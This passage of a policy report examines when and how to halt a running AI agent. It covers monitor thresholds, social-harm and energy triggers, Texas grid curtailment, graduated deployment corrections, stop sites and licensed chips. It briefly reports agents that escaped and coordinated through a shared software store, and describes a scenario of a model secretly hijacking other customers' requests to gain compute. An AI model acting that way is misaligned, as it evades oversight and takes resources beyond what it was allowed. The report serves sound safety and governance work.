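Violations also made up 38 of the 72 test runs, a far higher share than in normal use, so nine in ten alarms were correct. If one run in 10,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in 1,250 would be correct. The monitor could still be used to choose runs for a second check, but it should not halt a system by itself. For a drafter, the most useful result is probably that different tasks need different triggers. The purchasing agent's emails to suppliers need a stricter trigger than its stock counts.

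### Silence, complaints and orders from outside

Any trigger that relies on measurements fails if they stop arriving. A late reading can be as bad as a missing one, as with Knight's screen, so the company should check the age of each reading as well as its value. A one-minute gap in readings leaves 40 orders unmonitored. Halting the agent after five seconds without a reading would reduce that to three or four, but would also halt it at every brief network fault.

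Reports from affected people cover harms that nobody thought to measure. They can also be abused, since a supplier could complain about a rival's orders to get them stopped. The response can therefore depend on how much support a complaint has. One complaint might pause orders to the supplier concerned, while complaints from three unrelated suppliers in a day might suspend all ordering.

An outside order is useful when the company cannot see the harm or has a reason to ignore it. But it can leave little time for argument. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company had 90 minutes to act, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. A genuine order should therefore trigger a stop whether or not the company agrees with the reasons, and the company can dispute the order afterwards.

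### Two triggers for social harm

A stop condition for social harm can be specific, even though social harm is harder to count than faulty orders. For the company's other system, which ranks job applicants, the trigger could be a low ratio between two groups' selection rates. If 21% of women and 30% of men reach an interview, the ratio is 0.7. The company could suspend the ranking when the ratio falls below 0.8 and have staff read the applications while someone investigates.

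The figure comes from the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines from 1978. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence that a hiring method has an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how this area of law may apply to AI.

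A company can still adopt 0.8 as its own trigger, though the rule's official status is now in doubt. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reported that a Justice Department opinion of June 2026 found the guidelines' approach inconsistent with the underlying statute. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

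The stop condition should also set a minimum number of applicants. If two groups of 100 have the same underlying 25% chance of selection, the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher one will still fall below 0.8 roughly a third of the time. With 1,000 in each group, this happens less than 1% of the time. A low ratio in a small sample calls for a closer look at the rankings before anyone suspends the system.

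California's PAUSE Act, or AB 1988, would have written a social trigger into law for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. The operator would have had to watch for a "credible crisis expression", a statement that reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. After the first such statement, the chatbot would warn the user and give contact details for a crisis line. After a second within 72 hours, it would stop conversing until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange and documented the reasons for the next step (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1988*, 2026).

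The bill has not become law. It passed the Assembly, but on 26 June its author had a final Senate committee hearing cancelled. That is the last action listed in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026). An earlier version required a fixed 20-minute pause, which would have ended even if no one had looked at the conversation.

The trigger is well designed in some respects. It has a count, a time window and a mild first response, and it requires the operator to judge statements in context rather than by keywords alone. But the two detections are not independent, because a monitor that mistakes one passage of a user's crime novel for a threat will probably make the same mistake with the next. The bill also sets no deadline for the moderator's review, so someone in real distress at night could lose the conversation and have only the crisis line's details until a moderator was free.

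### Triggers that a company judges for itself

Many legal triggers, including the AI Act's duty on deployers to suspend a risky system, rely on the company's own judgment of the danger. A company that doubts the danger can keep the system running, and outsiders will find it hard to prove the doubt was unreasonable. The stopping rule suggests that companies that bear little of the harm will tend to wait too long.

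Self-judgement can also fail without bad faith. Before the 2012 disaster, Knight's own staff concluded that its controls met the SEC's rule. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, a trading desk mistakenly used test data to produce live prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not consider whether other systems could also send bad orders.

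OpenAI faced a harder judgement about whether to alert the police. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounts that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier, after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but had not alerted the police. After the attack, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had opened another account. Its monitor had detected the posts, but OpenAI alone decided how serious they were. That decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, because most people who write violent messages presumably never attack anyone. A duty to report every flagged account would therefore flood the police with false alarms, like those from the monitor in the earlier example. The PAUSE Act would not have settled when to alert the police either, because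 it left the moderator to follow the operator's own policy on whom to notify.

Drafters can reduce the problem by replacing opinions with events that other people can check. "Two suppliers dispute orders on the same day" is a better trigger than "management considers the risk serious", because the suppliers know whether it has happened. A company could still get around a fixed trigger by splitting one product into several item codes to keep each below its ceiling, and no list covers every danger. Managers should therefore be free to halt the agent for reasons nobody wrote down, but not to keep it running once a written condition has occurred. If the condition proves badly chosen, they can change it before the agent restarts and record the date, who changed it and why.

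## Setting limits on energy, water and emissions

The company can count its agent's orders, but it cannot read the electricity meter at the provider's data centre and may not know which country the data centre is in. Before energy use or emissions can trigger an intervention, someone has to measure how much electricity an order uses, find out how carbon-intensive that electricity is, and get both figures to the company while it can still act on them.

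### A formula for emissions per order

The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification* sets out a general method, which ISO/IEC (2024) published as the international standard ISO/IEC 21031. The score is a rate:

SCI = (E × I + M) / R

- E is the energy the software uses, in kilowatt-hours (kWh). It should include hardware reserved for the software, even when that hardware is idle.
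- I is the carbon intensity of the local electricity, in grams of CO2e per kWh. (CO2e expresses all greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.)
- M is the software's share of the emissions from making and disposing of the hardware, based on how long it reserves the hardware and how much of it.
- R is the number of units of work, which for the purchasing agent means orders.

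Suppose each order uses 0.002 kWh, the grid emits 400 g per kWh, and the hardware adds 0.1 g. The score is 0.002 × 400 + 0.1, or 0.9 g per order. At 40 orders a minute around the clock, the agent places 57,600 orders a day, uses 115 kWh and causes about 52 kg of emissions.

A company cannot lower its score by buying carbon offsets or renewable energy certificates. But the method lets it choose between the grid's average intensity and its marginal intensity, meaning the emissions from the power stations that meet additional demand. Two companies could therefore report different scores for identical work, so a shared limit would have to specify which intensity to use.

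Halting the agent cannot undo the emissions from manufacturing the server (M), so a trigger should count only the 0.8 g per order that a halt would avoid, or about 46 kg a day.

### Where to draw the boundary

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of the machines that ran Google's Gemini assistant in May 2025. Its figure for the median text prompt more than doubles when the measurement includes more of the system.

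| What the figure includes | Energy per median prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips only, in the most efficient tenth of data centres | 0.10 Wh |
| AI chips only, across all data centres | 0.14 Wh |
| Also ordinary processors and memory | 0.20 Wh |
| Also machines kept idle in reserve | 0.22 Wh |
| Also cooling and power conversion | 0.24 Wh |

A provider could meet a limit of 0.15 Wh by counting only its chips and break the same limit by counting everything.

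The choice of what to measure matters because chips are the easiest part to measure. *ProgRouter* (2026) describes software that splits a task among several models within an average energy budget, such as 4,800 joules (1.3 Wh). The software counts only the energy used by the graphics chips and treats other energy use as negligible. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured a whole server with chips from the same product line and found that they used only 55–59% of its energy.

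Even Google's widest boundary excludes training, users' devices and the network outside its data centres. A company choosing between two models should ask about training, because the money it spends helps pay for the next model. But a stop condition should not count training emissions, because they have already happened.

### What a request uses

Elsworth and colleagues reported that the median Gemini prompt used 0.24 Wh of electricity and 0.26 ml of water, and emitted 0.03 g of CO2e. In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave similar figures of 0.34 Wh and about 0.3 ml for an average ChatGPT query, but did not explain how the company had measured them. Mistral, a French developer, reported much higher figures of 45 ml of water and 1.14 g of CO2e for a 400-token reply. Part of the gap is probably because Mistral used a life-cycle assessment, which counts more sources of water use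 and emissions.

Google's carbon figure is also lower because the company takes credit for the carbon-free power it buys, which reduces its carbon intensity from 345 g per kWh to 94 g. The SCI does not allow this credit. At 345 g, the median prompt would cause about 0.09 g, nearly three times the published figure.

The water figure covers cooling at the data centre but not the water that power stations use. At Google's average of 1.15 litres per kWh, the purchasing agent would use roughly 130 litres a day, about as much as one person uses at home in Britain.

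A median describes a typical request reasonably well but is a poor basis for a limit on total use. Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranked the models, and reported the average for the model that handled the middle prompt. If heavy users of another model doubled their consumption, the published number might not change.

In *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, Garland and Heneghan (2026) simulated six kinds of request, from casual chat to difficult problem-solving, on hardware and models like those of the leading providers. The median request used 0.297 Wh, close to the companies' figures, but the mean was 0.797 Wh. The most demanding tenth of requests used 58% of the electricity.

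Agents widen the gap between estimated and actual electricity use because one visible prompt can set off many model calls that the user never sees. Garland and Heneghan calculated that an institution that multiplies a typical per-prompt figure by its number of visible prompts would underestimate its AI electricity use by a factor of about 3.4 today, and about 15 in a 2030 scenario with many agents. These results come from a model that relies on an assumed mix of tasks. Their estimate for a university with 20,000 students in 2026 ranges from 3.1 to 47.1 megawatt-hours a year, which is too wide for enforcing a ceiling.

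Luo and colleagues measured the energy used by an agent, based on a 27-billion-parameter model, on 50 software-repair tasks. Each task used about 0.83 kWh, roughly 3,500 times as much as Google's median prompt. That comparison exaggerates the difference because their server handled one request at a time and its chips were nearly idle while the agent ran tests, whereas commercial providers process many requests together. The same server used 63 times less energy per output token when it was busy answering many chat requests. Even with that full 63-fold reduction, a commercial provider would still use about 13 Wh per task, more than fifty times Google's figure.

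### Why tokens are a poor substitute

A deployer that cannot measure energy might limit tokens instead, since providers usually bill by them, but tokens differ greatly in how much energy they need. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) found that 94.8% of the tokens in coding agents' work were earlier text that the model read again from a stored copy, which generally takes much less computation than reading it for the first time. Agents may also pass work to sub-agents, whose model calls do not fully appear in the main agent's log. A token limit could therefore stop a run that uses little energy and miss one that uses a lot.

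*Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reported that there was no standard benchmark for agents' energy use and that existing trackers could not follow a run across several models and machines.

The best-known comparison of individual models is AI Energy Score, which runs each model on the same tasks and the same type of chip, then gives it a star rating. Elsworth and colleagues note that it focuses on the chips and processes one request at a time, which is probably not how a commercial service runs. The ratings can help a company choose a model, but they don't measure how much energy its agent uses on a given day.

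Standards bodies are working on broader methods. In 2025, ISO and IEC published TR 20226, a technical report on AI's environmental sustainability, and IEEE's project P7100 concerns how to measure AI's environmental impacts. Because a technical report only provides information, TR 20226 does not require anyone to stay below a limit.

*Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a research review, suggests measuring energy per successful task. This would suit the purchasing agent, because an agent that uses little energy per token but fails half its orders would score badly. It would also expose needlessly complex designs. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared several arrangements of agents on programming work and found that the more complex ones generally used more energy but rarely performed better overall.

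### A ceiling and a graded response

Under the stopping rule, ordinary emissions do not justify halting the agent. If each tonne of CO2e does $200 of harm, the agent's 46 kg a day costs society about $9. Halting the agent costs $50,000, so a halt would have to prevent about fifteen years of these emissions to be worthwhile.

Halting an agent is easier to justify when it is using electricity and achieving nothing. Stopping one that has spent all night retrying a failed order loses almost no useful work, saves money and reduces emissions. Resource limits should therefore mainly catch waste, and should trigger less disruptive responses in all other cases. The figures below are invented.

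| Reading | Response |
|---|---|
| The grid's carbon intensity passes 500 g per kWh | Delay orders that can wait until the next day |
| Electricity emissions pass 55 kg in a day, about 20% above normal | Send simple orders to a smaller model and tell a buyer |
| One order has used 0.02 kWh, ten times the normal amount | End that task and pass it to a buyer |
| Hourly electricity use triples without any rise in completed orders | Suspend the agent |

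Delaying work until the grid is cleaner can reduce emissions by a useful amount. Suppose a third of orders fall in hours when the grid emits 550 g per kWh, a third at 400 g and a third at 250 g. Moving the first group to the cleanest hours would save 0.6 g on each of its 19,200 orders, or 11.5 kg a day, a quarter of the emissions from electricity. This assumes that average intensity is the right measure. If a gas-fired power station would supply the additional electricity at either time, the delay would not reduce emissions.

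Slowing the hardware is less reliable. When Luo and colleagues cut the power limit on each chip from 400 to 300 watts during a reasoning task, the model ran about three times slower and used 2.5 times as much energy per token, because the rest of the server drew power for longer. On a server handling four chat requests a second, the same cut saved about 4%. Operators need to test a power limit on the actual workload before treating it as an environmental measure.

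Stopping a task early can also waste energy. *AgentStop* (2026) describes a program for agents on personal devices that predicts from a run's first steps whether the run will fail. On a set of factual questions, ending the likely failures reduced wasted energy by 25% and reduced the agent's useful results by less than 5%. But the program's predictions were only moderately accurate, and stopping as early as possible sometimes increased waste because it ended runs that would have succeeded, wasting the energy already spent on them.

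All of these triggers need timely data. Garland and Heneghan note that Google's cloud service gives customers carbon figures that include its Gemini models, while Microsoft's emissions dashboard for its office software did not cover its Copilot assistant. Figures built around billing are useful for annual accounts, but the company needs to know about a runaway task within minutes. It could measure the energy used by a few hundred sample orders on a comparable server, work out how energy relates to running time and number of model calls, and set automatic limits on time and calls. A contract could require the provider to supply actual energy readings later.

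### Reporting is not stopping

European law mostly requires disclosure. Annex XI of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption and give that information to the authorities on request. The requirement is listed with details of the model's development, so it seems to mainly cover training. Providers of open models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk. The Act also requires the Commission to request standards on reducing the energy and other resources that high-risk systems consume.

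A separate 2024 EU regulation requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, water use, waste heat and renewable supply to a European database every year. Each report covers a whole building, so it cannot show which AI system used the power, and a high figure does not oblige the operator to switch anything off.

No instrument in Perez's survey appears to provide for halting a running AI system because it uses too much energy or water. The AI Act comes closest. It counts serious harm to the environment as a serious incident, which the provider of a high-risk system must report and take corrective action on. Article 82 also lets authorities act against a high-risk system that threatens "other aspects of public interest protection". These provisions might apply if a system controlling a water-treatment works polluted a river, but are unlikely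 to apply to a system only because it uses a lot of electricity.

### Cutting power in Texas

Texas can order a data centre to stop drawing power, but the aim is to prevent blackouts. The main law, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, passed in 2025, applies to the grid run by ERCOT, the state's main grid operator. The state's Public Utility Commission adopted the last rule in the table under the same law, as the Texas Register (2026) recorded in April.

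| Who it covers | What happens in an emergency |
|---|---|
| Large customers connected after 2025, except critical industrial and gas facilities | The utility can cut their power when it has to disconnect customers |
| New sites above 75 megawatts with backup for at least half their demand | They must use the backup or cut demand once ERCOT has used most of its other options |
| Volunteers with at least 75 megawatts of demand | They cut demand for payment, with at least 24 hours' notice |
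| Large data centres that share a grid connection with an existing power station | They must be able to stop drawing grid power within 30 minutes, without payment |

The commission first applied the 30-minute rule to a contested case in July 2026, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*. The case concerned a planned 260-megawatt AI data centre beside a wind farm, which its developers are building with Google. The developers argued that shutting down so quickly could damage servers and cause data loss. The commission replied that the grid's needs took priority and that the developers had accepted the risk in return for a faster connection. However, it agreed that ERCOT should give an hour's warning when practicable.

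The developers also objected that a neighbouring data centre already had to cut its demand by the full output of the same wind farm. The commission answered that if only one of the two stopped, the other would use the wind farm's electricity and none would reach the grid. Halting one agent to save a shared resource has the same problem if another agent can use what the first one releases.

Texas has since softened some requirements for new sites. In September, the commission adopted connection standards after dropping a non-refundable fee and extending deadlines (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). Governor Greg Abbott had ordered an audit of proposed data centres in August, which paused new connections. ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). In Virginia,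 Loudoun County's board voted in September to pause new applications (DCD, *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*). These pauses do not stop systems that are already running.

A badly controlled stop can threaten the grid, because a large data centre that suddenly disconnects upsets the balance between supply and demand. Texas therefore also approved rules that require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances. An industry representative quoted in E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* put the cost at $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt. Large power users dispute ERCOT's authority to impose the rules and may sue.

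Texas officials can use these powers only when the grid's reliability is at risk, so S.B. 6 does not give them a general power to shut down dangerous AI. The Act is also not an environmental law. Switching to backup generators, which usually burn diesel or gas, may increase emissions, although existing pollution limits still apply.

### Would a carbon price work better?

Total use can keep rising under an efficiency limit. If the agent's score fell from 0.9 g to 0.6 g per order and the company then doubled its orders, total emissions would rise by a third. Google reported that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, while the company's total electricity use grew from 2023 to 2024. These figures do not prove that efficiency caused the growth, because the periods differ and the total includes much more than AI, but they show why a limit per order also needs a daily ceiling.

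A limit in one country can also move an agent's work to another where electricity causes more emissions. Garland and Heneghan list figures of about 41 g of CO2e per kWh of electricity in France, 384 g in the United States and 671 g in India. A French limit that pushed the agent's work to an American data centre would multiply the work's electricity emissions by about nine.

A carbon price avoids much of this trouble within the area it covers. Power stations pay for each tonne they emit, so electricity costs more where it is dirtier, and nobody has to decide which software deserves electricity. At $100 a tonne, the purchasing agent would cost its company about $5 a day more. That would hardly change the company's behaviour, but the agent's emissions also do little harm, and cutting emissions from a factory furnace might be much cheaper. Where governments already cap power stations' total emissions,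 as the EU does, halting an AI system may achieve even less, because another company can use the emission allowances this frees.

For ordinary emissions, a carbon price seems clearly better than a stop. But many places have no carbon price or set it too low, and companies there may still want ceilings of their own. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1974 that fixed quantities work better than prices when harm rises steeply past a certain point. Climate damage depends on emissions that build up over decades, so a few extra tonnes on one day matter little. An overloaded grid can fail within minutes, so Texas has good reason to order a fixed cut.

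A carbon price does not cover water use, and a litre matters far more in a dry region during a drought than in a wet one. It would make sense to set a local limit that moves or delays the agent's work when reservoirs are low, provided the limit also counts any extra electricity used. Cooling with air instead of water generally takes more power.

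## Choosing how much to stop, where and in what order

Before a trigger fires, whether for faulty orders or wasted electricity, the company should decide how severe the response will be, where to apply it and what to do first. If it waits until afterwards, the purchasing agent will place another 40 orders during every minute of discussion.

### From throttling to shutdown

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gave one of the earliest detailed accounts of the options. At the time, some research on catastrophic risk from advanced AI focused on testing models before release, and very little public work covered what a developer should do if a model proved dangerous afterwards. The paper proposed that developers prepare five groups of measures: limits on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, limits on its capabilities, bans on particular uses, and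 shutdown. Developers could combine these measures and apply them by hand or automatically.

They wrote for developers of the most capable models, but a deployer can adapt the list.

| Response | For the purchasing agent | When it fits | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Cut the rate from 40 orders a minute to five | Harm grows with volume, or staff need time | One action can do all the damage |
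| Disable a capability | Block orders to new suppliers | Harm comes through one function | The agent can get the same result another way |
| Suspend an account or use | Stop ordering for one warehouse | Staff know where the harm comes from | The source can move to another account |
| Roll back | Return to last month's version | The fault arrived with an update | The older version has the same fault |
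| Shut down | End all of the agent's access | Nobody knows the cause, or every use is dangerous | People depend on the system and have no substitute |

Cutting the purchasing agent to five orders a minute removes seven-eighths of any over-ordering and gives a buyer twelve seconds to look at each order, but it does not stop a single fraudulent invoice for $2 million. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a developer that raises its hourly request limit, which makes long-running agents practical, including for people trying to destabilise a small country's government. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit some months later, after identifying the attackers.

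A developer can disable a capability, for example by letting an agent propose orders but not place them. The developer can also filter dangerous outputs, prevent customers from retraining the model, or reduce how much text it can consider at once. Even reducing the text limit would break any application that sends longer requests.

Providers need to know whose use to suspend. They can identify their paying customers fairly easily, but find it harder to tell apart the people who use those customers' apps. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from the software company MuleSoft that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's whole account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but a customer would want to test that claim.

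Rolling back to an earlier version restores normal service only if the update caused the problem. If the purchasing agent is misreading a supplier's new catalogue, last month's version may misread it too. Removing the new software made Knight Capital's losses worse. In another scenario in *Deployment Corrections*, a model secretly hijacks other customers' requests to gain computing power. The developer shuts it down and does not substitute any earlier model until engineers have checked whether that model could do the same.

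A developer can shut down a model by withdrawing it from the market, disconnecting the machines that run it, banning its return until an independent review, or destroying it along with its data. Destruction shouldn't be part of an emergency response, because investigators may need the model to find out what happened.

In a follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), some of the same researchers placed these measures within several layers of defence and repeated that they need set thresholds and continuous monitoring. The AI Kill Switch Act, now before the U.S. Congress, uses the same term for its "graduated deployment-corrections framework". The bill lists a move to a backup or an earlier version as a separate response, while the 2023 paper mostly treated it as a fallback for customers. If the Secretary of Homeland Security adopted the framework, it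 would apply as soon as there was evidence of a credible risk, whereas the bill's emergency orders could be issued only after an incident.

### Six places to halt an agent

The same response can have quite different effects depending on where someone applies it. Perez identifies six stop sites in a running agentic system, adapted here to the purchasing agent.

| Stop site | Who usually controls it | What a halt achieves | What survives |
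|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | Provider | The model requests no new orders | Requests already made, which the program may still carry out |
| Tool interfaces | Deployer | The program cannot reach a supplier or the payment account | Other routes, such as a reseller that still accepts the agent's login |
| The program's server | Deployer or cloud company | The program stops placing orders | Its credentials, and any copy on another server |
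| The model's servers | Provider | The model answers nobody | The program and the requests it has already received |
| Chips | Chip maker or regulator, if the chips allow it | Nothing runs on those chips | Anything running on other chips |
| Power supply | Utility or data centre | The equipment in one place stops | Copies elsewhere, though local records may be lost |

The provider can block the model's output to one account, which affects one customer, or take the servers offline, which affects everyone who uses them. Either step may fail to stop the system if the controlling program switches to another company's model when the first stops responding, as some programs do to avoid interruptions.

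Cutting off tools is usually the best first step for a deployer, because the purchasing agent can do little harm if it cannot order or pay. But an agent that cannot reach one supplier may retry, choose another, or send the request by email, so the deployer needs to block the payment account as well as the individual ordering site.

A halt at any of these sites does not undo completed actions, such as sent messages or changes to records, whether in the company's own systems or elsewhere. Perez found no AI law in force that provides for a halt at several sites at once, and none that covers a deployment's servers, chips or power supply.

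The list of six omits a stop site that OpenAI's escaped agents used, a shared store of software components. The agents were supposed to work separately and to read the store without modifying it, but they communicated through it. Closing the store might have stopped them from coordinating, though each agent could have continued alone. A company with several purchasing agents should therefore know every place where one agent can leave a message for another.

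Who controls an AI system can also be less clear than the table suggests. TechTarget raises this question about AI embedded in business software. If the purchasing agent were a feature of the company's accounting package, the software vendor might run the controlling program and hold the supplier logins. The company's bank account might then be the only place where it could impose a stop without the vendor's help.

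### The least disruptive measure that works

Feldgoise and colleagues describe a similar set of what they call intervention levels, from hardware and physical infrastructure to software and communications. Each level has an owner who can carry out the halt. Their levels include network measures, which Perez does not list separately, such as temporarily blocking one internet address or cutting the connections between many.

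Every level, including hardware and software, offers both narrow and broad measures. In hardware, for example, an operator can disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre. A hardware halt isn't necessarily more drastic than a software one, so a drafter has to specify how much to stop at each level as well as which level to use.

The right choice depends on the incident. Blocking an address or an account may be enough to stop a malicious customer of a commercial model. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures and more coordination. Whoever orders the halt has to work out where the incident comes from, find the least disruptive measure or combination of measures that will end it, identify and reach whoever owns each measure, and decide how to verify the result.

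The company can at least prepare the contact details. Containing Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008, took cooperation between antivirus firms, internet service providers and the organisations that manage domain names. A participant quoted by Perez said the coalition couldn't force its members to do anything because they would have quit. A company is in much the same position if no contract requires its cloud host to answer an emergency call.

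It makes sense to look for the least disruptive measure, but a narrow measure may not work. Suppose blocking one supplier costs $1,000 and has a 60% chance of ending the problem, while suspending all ordering costs $50,000 and is certain to end it. Staff need five minutes to see whether the block has worked. If it fails, the harm continues for those five minutes and the company still has to pay for the suspension.

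In general, suppose the narrow measure costs c and works with probability p, the broad one costs C, and harm continues at h dollars a minute for the t minutes it takes to check whether the narrow one worked. Trying the narrow measure first is cheaper when c + (1 − p)(ht + C) is less than C. With the figures above, this is true when harm is below $14,500 a minute. Knight Capital was losing more than $10 million a minute, so trying narrow repairs first made no sense.

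Stopping everything briefly and then restoring the healthy parts is often better than either option. The $50,000 is the cost of a long halt that delays production. A five-minute pause might cost almost nothing and would give staff time to find the faulty supplier. For a fast agent, it usually makes sense to start with a broad halt and then narrow it.

OpenAI overhauled its response procedure after the attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios, a monitor that reads its agents' written reasoning now alerts staff to apparent danger, and they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This is a good default because staff must pause the activity if they are still unsure. But the purchasing agent could place 1,200 orders in 30 minutes, so its pause should start immediately, before staff investigate. OpenAI says it wants severe problems to trigger fully autonomous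 shutdowns.

### Chips that need permission to run

Chips are currently the least usable of the six sites. Governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, but export controls do not switch off a chip that is already running. Several researchers have proposed chips that stop unless someone keeps authorising them.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a version called offline licensing. A licence is a cryptographic key that unlocks a set amount of computing work. When the chip has done that work, it shuts down or slows down until its operator obtains another licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) explains that a simple "off" signal would not be enough, because there is no reliable way to send one to chips that are in unknown locations, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet.

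Petrie's design scatters thousands of small security circuits through each chip. Each circuit controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition, and blocks it without recent authorisation. The circuits also generate one-time numbers that each new licence must match, so an operator cannot reuse an old licence. Bypassing a few circuits would not help, because errors in the others would still spoil the calculation.

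The technology has developed more slowly than some hoped. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) suggested that some existing chips might support licensing within a year through changes to their firmware, the built-in software that operates them. Nvidia's H100 appeared to have the necessary security features. The design had known weaknesses, but exploiting them might have required expensive equipment and been difficult to do on thousands of chips.

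Two years later, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, still placed enforcement inside chips among the least mature of 20 hardware measures. It would need 18 months to four years of research, then about four more years to spread widely enough. That would put widespread use between late 2031 and 2034.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) also rated chip-based controls low in technical readiness, a grade they gave to measures without a working prototype, and rated data-centre-level controls high. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank that proposed operating licences for chips in 2024, is more optimistic. According to Axios, versions of the technology already exist, though the think tank says they need hardening against sophisticated attacks. The two views may be compatible if the existing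 versions would not withstand a determined owner.

Perez sees an advantage in making a halt the default. Companies often decide for themselves whether a danger justifies one, but a licensed chip would stop unless someone approved its continued use. The benefit depends on who grants the licences and what evidence they see.

The length of a licence also sets the halt time. If each licence lasted a day, the purchasing agent could place up to 57,600 orders after the authority decided to stop renewing. If licences were very short, an hour's failure at the licensing office could halt every customer at once. A licence also applies to everything on the chip, so withholding it to stop the purchasing agent might cut off a hospital that uses the same chip.

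An ordinary company can use the idea without special chips. It could give the purchasing agent a payment key that expires every minute and have an independent monitor renew it while orders look normal. If the monitor detected a problem or failed, the agent could place at most about 40 more paid orders. The agent must not be able to renew the key itself.

### Models that anyone can download

Most provider-side measures depend on customers reaching the model through the provider's own service. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and the developer cannot throttle, suspend or recall it. The developer can release a corrected version and ask people to switch, but the old copies still work. O'Brien and colleagues therefore excluded open models from their framework and called its restrictions "largely unenforceable" for them. A developer has the same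 problem if its weights are stolen.

A system built on an open model can still be easy to stop. If the purchasing agent used an open model on the company's own server, the company would control the model, the program and the payment key, and could disable all three without contacting a provider. Stopping such a system is hard mainly when the person running the model refuses to stop it or wants the harm to occur.

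Outsiders then have to act at the remaining sites. Banks can block payments, and websites can refuse connections. Cloud companies may be especially useful. *Deployment Corrections* notes that most large deployments, including those of open models, run on computers these companies own. They can often identify who rented the machines, and can turn them off. They have much less influence over someone who runs a smaller model on private hardware.

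Barnett and colleagues think it is very hard to stop people from using dangerous models once the weights are public. Developers might one day build models that run only on certain chips, but the researchers rate that technology's readiness as low. They rate the readiness of limits on open releases as high, because a developer can choose not to publish the weights. Withholding them also gives up benefits, including outside research into the model's risks, so it makes most sense for models whose misuse could be catastrophic.

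An open model can even force another company to halt its service. In another scenario from *Deployment Corrections*, people use a leaked model to defeat the safety filters of a different company's service. That company considers keeping its approved customers connected but concludes that attackers could break into their accounts. It withdraws its model from everyone, although its own weights never leaked.

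### A safe state for the purchasing agent

Whether the purchasing agent has reached a safe state depends on which sites the company has stopped and what it has preserved, as Perez observes of agents generally. A useful definition therefore consists of conditions that someone can check:

- None of the agent's credentials can place an order or make a payment.
- No order is waiting in the queue, in a timer or in a standing arrangement with a supplier.
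- Every order sent since the fault began has a status and a named person responsible for it.
- Staff have copied the records to storage that the agent cannot reach.
- A buyer has taken over the essential purchases.

Some orders may still be in dispute, and the company may owe a supplier money. Those consequences are acceptable if a person is handling them and they cannot grow unnoticed.

The last condition also has a time limit, because a buyer cannot keep up with an agent that places 57,600 orders a day. Suppose the factory would have to close if it ran short of any of 60 items. A buyer who can place 20 orders an hour needs three hours to cover them all. If one item will run out in two hours, the company needs to add a second buyer or change which items the buyer orders first.

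### The halt, step by step

In this invented example, the agent begins over-ordering at 10:00. It reaches an automatic ceiling one minute later, with 40 orders sent and 12 more queued.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 10:01:00 | The controlling program blocks new orders, freezes the queue and alerts the duty manager and the buyer |
| 10:01:20 | A separate service revokes the payment key and the agent's supplier logins |
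| 10:01:50 | A test order and a test payment both fail |
| 10:05 | Buyers start to cancel or settle the 40 orders |
| 10:15 | Engineers disable the nightly reordering task and cancel standing orders |
| 10:20 | Engineers finish copying the queue and other records to separate storage |
| 10:30 | A buyer formally takes over the 60 essential items |
| 11:00 | The duty manager has confirmation from every site |

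The halt time is one minute and 50 seconds, because the agent can't buy anything after that. The company reaches the safe state at 11:00. Keeping these two times separate prevents a company from reporting a fast halt while dozens of unwanted orders remain unresolved.

Except in cases of fraud, blocking new orders comes first because it takes effect immediately and leaves everything else intact. Some services issue a temporary pass at login that can remain valid after someone cancels the original key. The test at 10:01:50 should use the agent's existing session, because a new login might fail while that session still works.

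Buyers need their own supplier logins in advance, so they can cancel orders after the agent's logins stop working. Without them, the company has to leave the agent's logins active until a fixed script has finished the cancellations.

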